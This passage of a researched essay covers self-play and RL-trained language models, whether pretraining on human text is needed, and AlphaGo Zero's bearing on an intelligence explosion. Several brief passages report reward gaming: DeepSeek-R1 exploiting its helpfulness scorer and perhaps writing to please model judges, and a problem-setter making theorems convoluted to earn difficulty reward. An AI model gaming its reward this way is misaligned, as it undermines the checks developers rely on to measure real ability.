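Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. (The full reward also includes a smaller matter, whether the answer follows the required format.)

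If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. This is why pretraining matters so much. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game has a winner, but a language model with random parameters would produce gibberish and almost never a correct solution.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised its score to 86.7%. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. That is close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run, though DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a far larger network.

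The model's answers also grew much longer during training. It began to check its work, try alternatives and write "wait" before correcting itself, although nobody had rewarded these habits directly. Human text contains many examples of them, so the model may have learned them in pretraining and used them more once they led to more reward.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, which made its output hard to read. DeepSeek trained its next model, DeepSeek-R1, on examples of readable reasoning and added several further stages of training. DeepSeek-R1 scored only slightly higher on the AIME, at 79.8%, but reached the 96th percentile on the programming site Codeforces, up from the 80th for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Later models have surpassed these scores, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has become a standard way to train language models.

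### Models that set their own problems

Guo and colleagues removed human solutions from this stage of training, but people still supplied the questions. Several groups have since tried to remove human questions too, usually by having one copy of a pretrained model set problems and another solve them.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses short computer programs as problems, which the model both sets and solves. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the model may have to predict the output for an input of 3, find an input that gives 7, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to check the answer. If the model solves a problem a fraction *s* of the time, it gets a reward of 1 − *s* for setting it, or nothing if *s* is 0 or 1. Setting a problem that it solves one time in four therefore gives a reward of 0.75.

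Self-teaching raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of coding and mathematics. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off at around 200 steps, while the two larger ones were still improving. A model from a different family, Llama, gained only 3.2 points, so the result depends heavily on what a model has learned in pretraining.

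R-Zero works without any outside checker. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have a "Challenger" write mathematics questions and a "Solver" answer each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a fraction *p* of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

1 − 2|*p* − ½|

which is highest when half of them agree. The Solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree.

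A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 42.6 to 49.9 on mathematics tests over three rounds of training, and then its scores fell. (The abstract gives a gain of 6.49 points, slightly less than the table does.) A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. If six answers out of ten contain the same error, a majority vote accepts it, and training rewards the error and makes it more common. This may not fully explain the decline, but a checker like Python or Lean would have rejected the wrong answer.

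*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to AlphaGo Zero, because its model plays games against itself. The games are noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. The rules decide who wins, and the opponent's moves create new problems. Playing these games raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5, although the training contained none of the test material. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7.

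An equally strong opponent helped here, as it does in Go. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, it learned to beat that opponent and its progress on the reasoning tests levelled off. In some games one side has an advantage, such as moving first in noughts and crosses, so Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average for that side in that game. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote almost nothing except its move. They trained the model for 400 steps, which is too few to tell whether the gains would have lasted.

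### Why the gains stop

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a systematic study of these methods in which training usually collapsed unless something controlled both the quality of the training data and how closely the reward matched reality. A reliable checker keeps the reward accurate, but it doesn't stop a model from setting itself useless problems.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a problem-setter working in Lean was rewarded more for difficult theorems and learned to make them difficult by making them convoluted. Solving them gave the model the wrong kind of practice. Late in training, over 80% of the problem-setter's theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the human problems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long.

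The proposed remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts from theorems that the model has failed to prove. For each one, the problem-setter writes a simpler, related theorem. Another copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and natural the new theorem is. The problem-setter's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score, so a difficult but pointless theorem earns little. For example, if the solver succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, the difficulty score is 0.75, and a Guide score of 0.8 makes the reward 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

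Bailey and colleagues ran this method on 3,323 theorems with a 7-billion-parameter model, for much longer than earlier experiments. It solved, in 8 million attempts, almost a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary RL never solved in 4 million. The Guide may have contributed only modestly. Curves fitted to the results level off at 67.1% of all the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and the fits are uncertain by about 1.1 points. About a third of the theorems would remain unsolved even with the Guide, although translation errors may have made some of them impossible to prove.

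They also tested a problem-setter that does not learn, like the one in AlphaProof's test-time RL. This method beat ordinary RL, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the setter could write. AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved automatically, but a problem-setter has to learn what would help the solver next, which is itself difficult.

*CompassPlay* (2026) measures that help more directly. For each new problem, it calculates how training on the problem would change the solver's parameters, and rewards the problem-setter if the change would also help with a set of reference tasks. Compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, this added 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. In Lean, it took 40% less computing time than a difficulty reward to solve as many problems. However, the coding experiment relied on a small set of outside examples, so the standard for what was worth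 learning did not come entirely from the model.

| System | Sets the problems | Checks the answers | Gain | When gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters | the model itself | Python | 40.2 to 50.4 | still improving after 200 steps |
| R-Zero, 4 billion | a copy of the model | the solver's majority vote | 42.6 to 49.9 | after three rounds, then scores fell |
| SPIRAL, 4 billion | the opponent's moves | the rules of three games | 34.0 to 44.5 | unknown, as training ended at 400 steps |
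| Self-Guided Self-Play, 7 billion | a copy of the model, scored by another | Lean | a ceiling 7% higher than ordinary RL's | slowing towards a predicted 67.1% |

The gains are not comparable across rows because the tests differ.

### New ability, or the same ability more often?

A model that scores higher after RL may have learned to solve new problems. Or it may give more reliably the right answers that it could already give now and then. Researchers try to separate these with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

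1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Before training, a model might solve one problem on a test in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and never solve the second.

| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, yet the model can now solve fewer problems than before.

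Yue and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to choose well among solutions it could already produce after pretraining. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The base models already produced correct outputs within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

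A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, and this matters more as *k* grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking numbers at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues addressed this by checking some of the mathematical reasoning by hand and by also using coding tasks, where guessing is much harder, so their finding can't be dismissed as luck.

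A "new ability" has to mean solving problems that the model could not have solved before with any realistic number of attempts. The limit on attempts matters because a language model usually gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. If unlimited attempts counted, AlphaGo Zero would have learned nothing either, since its untrained network also gave some probability to every brilliant move.

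There is good evidence that longer training can achieve this. After its main RL run, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. Bailey and colleagues' method solved more theorems than repeatedly sampling the starting model, which is pass@*k* with a very large *k*. Their model had trained on those same theorems, so this doesn't show that it became better at mathematics in general. But if training had only made the model more reliable, it should not have solved more theorems than repeated sampling did.

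These results can be reconciled with those of Yue and colleagues. In RL on a fixed set of questions, the model learns only from those it sometimes gets right, so training is likely to strengthen abilities it already has. AlphaProof's variants and Bailey and colleagues' simpler theorems give the model intermediate steps towards problems it always gets wrong. The research results of 2026 also make it unlikely that training only refines answers the model could already produce, though they don't separate the effect of RL from that of larger models and more search.

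### Beyond the reach of a checker

Skills carry over from one checkable subject to another. Absolute Zero trained only on code, yet its 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, three times its gain in coding. Liu and colleagues used a language model to look for habits that SPIRAL might have transferred from games to mathematics. Case-by-case reasoning appeared in about 72% of game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training. Expected-value calculations, which are useful in poker, appeared in 78% of the transcripts and 28% of the solutions.

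R-Zero's mathematics training also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on broader reasoning tests from 26.3 to 31.2. Those tests have known answers too, so the gain is evidence of transfer to new subjects, but not to work that nobody can mark automatically, such as writing an essay or giving advice.

The development of DeepSeek-R1 offers a rough test of that. Guo and colleagues measured the model before and after a stage of RL devoted to reasoning, and again before and after a final stage that added rewards for general helpfulness and safety. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests:

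| Test | Before reasoning RL | After reasoning RL | Before final stage | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reasoning RL added 15 points in mathematics but had little consistent effect on open-ended requests, where one score rose and the other fell. Those two scores jumped only when training directly rewarded answers to such requests. Even that jump may overstate the improvement, because the helpfulness reward came from a network trained on another language model's preferences, collected with Arena-Hard's own prompt format. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore have partly learned to write answers that language-model judges rate highly.

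Guo and colleagues used rewards of this kind for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit the scorer. They consider reinforcement learning for tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, an open problem.

One response is to train the judge as well. *J-Zero* (2026) has a problem-setter, a solver and a judge that improve together, on tasks with and without automatic checks. Its judge still depends on prepared examples in which one answer is better than another. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that a reward from a judge can be no better than the judge. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, because people often learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own answers imperfectly.

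A proof checker such as Lean cannot test whether a theorem is interesting or a new definition is worth having. Hubert and colleagues identify this as the next difficulty for AlphaProof, whose competition problems all use a fixed library of known concepts. Research mathematicians also add new concepts to the library, and nobody yet knows how to compute a reward for doing that well.

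## Could a broad superintelligence learn without human data?

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but the systems that now lead in language, mathematics and programming all began by learning from human writing. Some researchers think starting this way limits how far such systems can go. They include David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, a co-founder of modern reinforcement learning who once taught Silver.

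### The case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitating people has made AI competent at a huge range of tasks, but doubt that imitation alone can make it superhuman at many of them. Developers have used, or will soon have used, most of the text that could improve a strong system, and existing text doesn't contain undiscovered theorems and technologies. Human ratings don't solve this, because raters will mark down a new strategy if they don't see why it is good.

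Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience. A chatbot usually answers a question and carries little over to the next conversation, so the results of its advice can't improve its later answers. A health assistant connected to a wearable sensor could follow one person's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice accordingly.

They also want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which measure what an action causes in the world. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, the score is a prediction, and an agent trained on it won't be rewarded for a good recipe that the expert expected to be bad. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports whether it was tasty, the report is a grounded reward, even though it comes from a person. Exam results could be grounded rewards for a language tutor, and strength measurements could be grounded rewards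 for a system that designs materials.

Users want different things, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to build a suitable reward from such measurements. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and it would adjust the mixture over time according to the user's satisfaction. They also mention the hypothesis that a single simple reward could be enough to produce broad ability, since achieving a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. For instance, an agent rewarded only for a shop's profit would have to predict demand, bargain with suppliers and understand customers.

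Game-playing programs have not shown that a broad superintelligence could learn without human data. Silver and Sutton concede that these agents "did not leap the gap" between simulations, where the reward is precise, and open-ended problems in the real world. They think the leap is now possible because agents can operate computers and reinforcement learning has begun to work on open-ended reasoning. This is a forecast, and they describe no experiment in which an agent learned a broad range of real tasks this way.

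Grounded rewards can also be slow to arrive. Suppose a language tutor has 100,000 pupils who each take an exam every three months. The tutor would get 400,000 results a year, and would need about 12 years to collect as many as AlphaGo Zero got in three days. A pupil's result also depends on school, health and effort, so it is weaker evidence about the tutor's choices than a Go result is about the moves.

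Silver and Sutton's main evidence that the change has begun is AlphaProof. They say it started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more, but they leave out its pretraining on code and mathematical text. Because AlphaProof relied on human data, it is good evidence that experience can add a great deal to such data, but no evidence that experience can replace it.

Silver and Sutton's claim that agents trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" also looks wrong now, at least if it covers any system that starts from human text. In 2026, such systems proved theorems that no human had managed to prove. Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that practice with automatic checks is itself a kind of experience.

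### Two companies and their plans

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to avoid imitation altogether. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, an investor in the company, so this is a backer's account of what Ineffable hopes to build.

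In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, as Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. The company appears to have published no experimental results. Kahn reports that six "cofounders" have joined it. Three of them worked on AlphaStar, so they know how weak that program was without human games.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. They aim for continual learning, in which a system keeps changing its parameters while people use it. A language model's parameters are normally fixed before release, so what a user tells it can affect the conversation but not the parameters.

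In Sequoia's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls synthetic data (training data that a program generates) "a big mistake". He and Javed base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, if only because it contains many other agents. So any simulation will be wrong somewhere, and an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

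Javed adds that people must decide which synthetic data is worth generating. He gives the example of a drone that steers by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would have to understand a lot about this kind of flight before they could produce useful data, whereas a drone could in principle learn from its own flights. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objects that companies have trained self-driving cars largely in simulation. Javed replies that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators after comparing them with real roads. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it.

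Neither founder opposes using prior knowledge. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as the system can keep learning afterwards. Oak Lab's objection to today's language models is therefore narrower than Ineffable's, and the lab could succeed without showing that human data is unnecessary.

Its main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network already knows. Training changes each parameter by

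change = −step size × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the parameter affects the error on the new example. Suppose two parameters both have a gradient of 2, and one of them is essential to an old skill. With a shared step size of 0.1, both move by 0.2. If the essential parameter has its own step size of 0.001, it moves by only 0.002 and the skill mostly survives. Sutton wants networks to learn a separate step size for every parameter. He also wants them to keep adding new random units and testing which ones help, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety in its random starting values.

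Sutton and colleagues published a method for adding such units, called continual backprop, in *Nature* before Oak Lab existed. The lab's own work, as the founders describe it, is still a plan. They hope for much better continual learning within a couple of years and a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts within five to ten years. When Sequoia's interviewers press them on the 20-watt figure, Javed concedes that just storing a trillion parameters would probably take more power than that today.

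### Pretraining on programs that a network writes

A small experiment comes much closer to starting from nothing. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks that both began with random parameters. The generator network writes short computer programs. The learner network receives only the programs' output and predicts it one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

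The programs use a tiny language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. For example, `+[.++]` sets a memory cell to 1, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, so it prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Any string of instructions will run, and with enough memory and time the language can express any computation. The training data could therefore contain any pattern that a computer can produce, but nearly all random programs print something useless.

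The generator needs a reward for finding the useful ones. Difficulty is the obvious choice, but random bytes are the hardest thing to predict and they teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs whose output would push the learner further along the path it has been taking. Leaving out a factor that rescales each parameter, the reward is

*r* = |**g** · **d**|

Here **g** is the gradient of the learner's error on the program's output, and **d** is how far each parameter has moved since the halfway point of training so far. In an invented learner with two parameters and **d** = (3, 0), three programs might score as follows:

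| Program's output | **g** | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a pattern the learner has mastered | (0.01, 0) | 0.03 |
| random bytes | (0, 5) | 0 |
| a harder relative of a familiar pattern | (2, 1) | 6 |

The data gets harder as the learner improves, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent grew stronger as AlphaGo Zero improved. By round 512 the generator had written programs for geometric, quadratic, cubic and Fibonacci-like sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these in 164 million programs drawn at random.

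They then tested the learner on natural data, which it had never trained on. The scores below are in bits per byte, so lower is better, and a blind guess among 256 values scores 8. They come from averaging the predictions of four models with a million parameters each:

| Data | Trained on random programs | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
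| C source code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |

It is remarkable that this works at all, but the text score is very poor by the standards of language models. A score of 5.34 bits per byte is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes, while current language models need less than 1 bit per byte for ordinary English. Even a program that used only the frequency of each character in English would do better, at around 4.5. The self-play learner had not been trained on English, so it had to infer even those frequencies from the passage itself.

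Larger models with more training did better, and the improvement followed a regular curve:

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

*L* is the error, *C* is the amount of computing, *A* is a constant and *E* is the lowest error that more computing can reach. For web text, the exponent *b* was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about 25% of the error above *E*. Published exponents for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which correspond to reductions of 10% to 20%.

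Self-play looks faster on that comparison, but its loss is on course to level off at a higher value. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, from contingent information, or facts about a particular world. Writing programs can teach a network that an opened bracket should close, but not that Paris is the capital of France. The researchers therefore see the method as a way to study universal structure, not as a replacement for natural data.

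Self-play might still prepare a model well for natural data. Cowsik and colleagues trained a model with 24.4 million parameters on recorded sounds, once from random parameters and once after self-play. Self-play cut the sound data it needed from 496 million tokens to 320 million. For photographs, the figure fell from 588 million to 421 million. The final errors with and without self-play differed much less, though, and these savings don't account for the computing used for self-play.

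Human knowledge also entered the experiments in other ways. Cowsik and colleagues chose some training settings by checking the error on web text and DNA, and chose their reward after trying several. Training a model on sentences from random artificial grammars, a kind of data that people had designed to resemble language, worked better than self-play on text and code but worse on images and sound.

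The experiment answers part of Javed's objection to synthetic data, because no expert had to pick the programs. Sutton's objection still stands, since a short program's output is a very small world. It is also unclear whether the result would hold at a larger scale, since all the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has 671 billion.

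### What human writing supplies

People don't learn from scratch either. In the interview with Sequoia, the investor Alfred Lin points out that human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human knowledge has grown enormously. A student can learn in a week what took earlier generations centuries of observation and argument. A superlearner without access to that knowledge would have to work out ideas like zero, the gene and inflation for itself.

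The evidence as of 2026 favors starting from human text. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem built on a construction by two human mathematicians, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn from rewards only because pretraining had already enabled it to get some answers right. These results show that human text is the best starting point anyone has tried at scale, but not that it is the only one that could work. Nobody has yet put comparable resources into learning without it, though Ineffable's $1.1 billion may help change that.

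Human writing also contains information about what people want. The reward network that Silver and Sutton propose would have to interpret a goal such as "improve my fitness", which takes a good deal of common sense and knowledge of language. A system that had never encountered people could become very good at proving theorems, but it would have no way of knowing which theorems people cared about.

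A broad superintelligence can't learn without any human data, because it must outperform experts in nearly all intellectual fields, and some of those fields consist largely of things people have written. Nobody could master French contract law, for example, without reading French law. But a system could read the law without first learning to imitate lawyers. Silver and Sutton observe that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience. A superlearner might similarly treat a library as part of the world it explores. It is still unclear whether imitation has to come first, but every broadly capable system so far has begun with it.

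### The abstraction barrier

Human writing may also do harm by fixing the concepts a system reasons with. Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher, raises this worry with his "abstraction barrier", the idea that a system trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones.

Eighteenth-century theories of heat show what such a barrier would mean. Many scientists then thought heat was a fluid that flowed from hot things to cold ones. A model trained on their books could have solved problems about the fluid and even predicted some new measurements correctly, but it might never have arrived at the idea that heat is the motion of tiny particles. Silver and Sutton similarly suggest that a system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by the spirits in things. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems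 will have to do the same.

If the barrier exists, it is a problem for imitation, because training a larger language model on more human text would not overcome it. Whether it gives a superlearner an advantage depends on its cause. If human text confines a system to old concepts, leaving out the text should help. If neural networks are bad at forming concepts, a superlearner would be worse off than a language model, because it would have no human concepts to borrow.

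There is some evidence that networks can form their own concepts, at least in games. AlphaZero's chess network contained ideas that world champions found unnatural and could partly learn. In 2019, MuZero learned a model and planned with it, although Sutton says in the Sequoia interview that no system in the field has done this. Javed makes the more careful claim that no system has done it with abstractions it discovered for itself. Even that is debatable, because MuZero learned its own way to represent a board.

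Systems trained on human text have made discoveries that a strict barrier would have prevented. Sendhil Mullainathan thinks the May 2026 disproof of Erdős's conjecture introduced some small new abstractions. The VP ≠ VNP proofs went well beyond earlier techniques. Genewein and colleagues also list faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Each of these results answers a question that people had already put in human terms, so more examples of this kind would add little.

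According to The Decoder, Sutton argued in June that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. In mathematics, a proof checker can evaluate them, so the argument applies at most to a language model working alone.

There may still be a weaker barrier that lets these systems invent useful tools but not a new framework on the scale of calculus. None has produced such a framework so far, but that is little evidence of a barrier, because people produce one only a few times a century and AI systems have been solving famous research problems for less than a year.

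### Results that would favour each side

Another superhuman game player would be little evidence that a broad superintelligence could learn from experience without human data. The case would be much stronger if a system with no pretraining learned several unrelated real tasks, such as programming, controlling a robot and planning chemistry experiments, using about the same total resources as a pretrained system. That total has to include all the self-play and failed experiments.

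A cheaper test would be to repeat the work of Cowsik and colleagues with models a thousand times larger. If self-play still saved a third of the natural data, and the saving was worth more than the computing it took, developers would have a practical reason to begin with self-play. If the advantage shrank as the models grew, ordinary pretraining would look better. Contrary to its hopes, Ineffable could also provide evidence for the value of human data if its superlearner stalled until someone gave it human examples, as AlphaStar did.

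The most telling evidence about the abstraction barrier would be a model passing Hassabis's 1911 test. This would count against the barrier, because a model trained only on old text would have reached a concept that the text did not contain. The barrier would look real if a self-taught system found a concept that scientists adopted, after language models with the same data and computing power had repeatedly missed it.

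## Does AlphaGo Zero's fast learning make an intelligence explosion more likely?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would design better AI systems, which would design better ones still, until they far exceeded human abilities. AlphaGo Zero's fast learning, which people who expect an explosion sometimes cite, is only indirect evidence about whether one will happen, because the program never designed anything.

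### Good's argument

I. J. Good made the argument in a few lines in 1965. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better still at designing machines.
5. So the process would repeat, and machine intelligence would "explode".

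Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first three steps of his argument are hard to fault. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is a better designer than any person, it should be able to improve on its own design unless it is already close to some physical limit.

Good's argument depends mostly on the fourth step, but that step is not enough to establish the conclusion. The argument also requires that each improvement be not much harder to find than the last. Suppose a machine makes itself 10% better, and its successors manage 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time. The improvements never stop, but every machine in the series is less than 22% better than the original.

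### Learning within a design, and changing the design

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still. Genewein and colleagues distinguish improvement through design from improvement through data. Design, which they compare to genes, covers a system's code, network structure, training method and hardware. Together these determine how capable the system could become with ideal data. They compare data to culture, because each generation learns from the results of the one before.

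Their example of improvement through data is AlphaZero, which, like AlphaGo Zero, learned from the moves its own searches found. By the end of AlphaGo Zero's run, its parameters had changed completely, but it still used the network layers, search rule and training schedule that people had chosen. Getting better at Go gave the program no way to change them.

Good's machine improves its own design, but people improved the design of DeepMind's Go programs, for instance by introducing residual blocks and combining the two networks.

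The distinction is less sharp for a general system. AlphaGo Zero's best games were useful only for learning Go, but a language model's output can include software, training data and papers on building AI. Genewein and colleagues count any result that saves later effort as improvement through data, so a general system could gain much more this way than a Go program could. They also describe a third kind of improvement, in which groups of agents specialise and put the resources they save into further specialisation. It is unclear how much this matters for AI, because today's agents are mostly copies of one general model with different instructions.

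### Fast at first, then slower

AlphaGo Zero's training was a feedback loop in which each version helped to produce a better one, and its progress still slowed down. The milestones that DeepMind published for the 40-day run, combined with the ratings in the 2017 paper, give a rough learning curve:

| Training time | Level reached | Elo | Average gain per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
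| Start | random play | below 0 | |
| 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | over 1,200 |
| 21 days | AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | about 62 |
| 40 days | final version | 5,185 | about 17 |

Later in training, each doubling of training time added a fairly steady number of points. Training time doubled about 2.8 times from day 3 to day 21, and each doubling added about 400 points. It nearly doubled again from day 21 to day 40, which added 327 points. If that pattern had continued, four more gains of roughly this size would have taken until day 640.

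Part of the explanation may be that nobody can play Go better than perfectly. A simpler reason not to expect acceleration is that a stronger AlphaGo Zero produced better games, but did not produce them faster or learn more efficiently from each one. In an intelligence explosion, greater ability would have to speed up the next improvement.

### How people made the learning cheaper

The computing power needed to learn Go fell sharply after 2017 because people improved the method. David Wu's 2019 paper compares his program KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's public version of AlphaZero. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, where one GPU-year is a single graphics processor running for a year. ELF OpenGo had used about 74 GPU-years, some 50 times as much.

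One of Wu's changes was to have the network predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, as well as who would win. The network could then also learn from each game which parts of the board had gone well or badly. Another change was to give most moves only a quick search, which let KataGo finish more games. It learned its policy only from the moves that got a full search.

Wu removed the techniques one at a time to see how much more training KataGo needed. Without the ownership and score predictions, it needed about 1.65 times as much, and without the mixture of quick and full searches, it needed about 1.37 times as much. Together, six techniques reduced the training needed by a factor of about nine. One of the six was a set of hand-made Go inputs, which would be no use in another field.

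KataGo's skill at Go played no part in producing these ideas. For this to count as Good's process, KataGo would have had to invent ownership prediction itself and then use the time it saved to invent something better.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing for years about "foom", their word for an AI system's very rapid rise to great power. Hanson expected progress to come from a large stock of knowledge and specialised parts, built by many firms that learn from one another. Yudkowsky expected better basic designs to matter more, so one project might pull far ahead.

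When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky argued that it favoured his side. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, reprints the argument. He made three main points. The program had become stronger after DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. One laboratory had built it from a simple design without a market of specialised suppliers. And computer Go had gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing all of them in about two years, without any self-improvement of the kind he had originally envisaged. He concluded that "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

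Hanson replied that the dispute was about one system outgrowing the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computers have long had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added another. But most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and Hanson expected a broadly capable AI to be complicated too. A small team can often make a big advance in one product, but it would be much stranger for a small team to make one across a whole economy.

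Hanson's interpretation is better if we consider only AlphaGo Zero. The program was so narrow that we can learn almost nothing from it about how complicated a general system has to be. Yudkowsky accepted that it was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. But he replied that people had still needed centuries to learn the game, and he asked his opponents to say openly that they were assuming the real world is much harder to learn. That is a fair request, but the assumption has held up reasonably well. AlphaStar was hopeless without human games, and today's broad systems all started from human text.

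Later events support Yudkowsky's view that the design can be simple. Language models use much the same kind of network for translation, programming and mathematics, which is evidence against the idea that each field needs its own collection of parts. Hanson also estimated from past progress that human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks far too long.

The prediction that one laboratory would pull far ahead has been less accurate. KataGo matched the leading public programs within two years of AlphaGo Zero's announcement, using fewer than 30 GPUs. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. No developer of general systems has had a lead like DeepMind's in Go in 2017, though a lead of a few weeks could still matter if progress became fast enough.

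Yudkowsky's point about speed is partly right. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point, and that a machine can pass it in days when practice is fast and easy to run and scoring is exact. That makes an intelligence explosion somewhat more plausible than it would be if learning always slowed near the human level. But AlphaGo Zero provides very little evidence about whether better AI systems are better at AI research.

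In a 2021 discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky described roughly how capable an AI would have to be to set off an intelligence explosion. He thought that a John von Neumann who could think very fast, read his own source code and try out altered copies of himself would very likely manage it. Someone less clever might too, but Yudkowsky was less sure of that. He confidently predicted an explosion for systems well above von Neumann's level.

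This threshold concerns the ability to do AI research, which AlphaGo Zero lacks entirely. It is also hard to apply to the systems of 2026. They prove theorems that the best living mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and their developers can run thousands of copies. They may already be better at mathematics than von Neumann was, yet people still direct the research that produces their successors. Either the threshold depends on other abilities, such as choosing good research questions, or it is higher than Yudkowsky thought, or the systems have not had enough time.

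### Machines that improve learning methods

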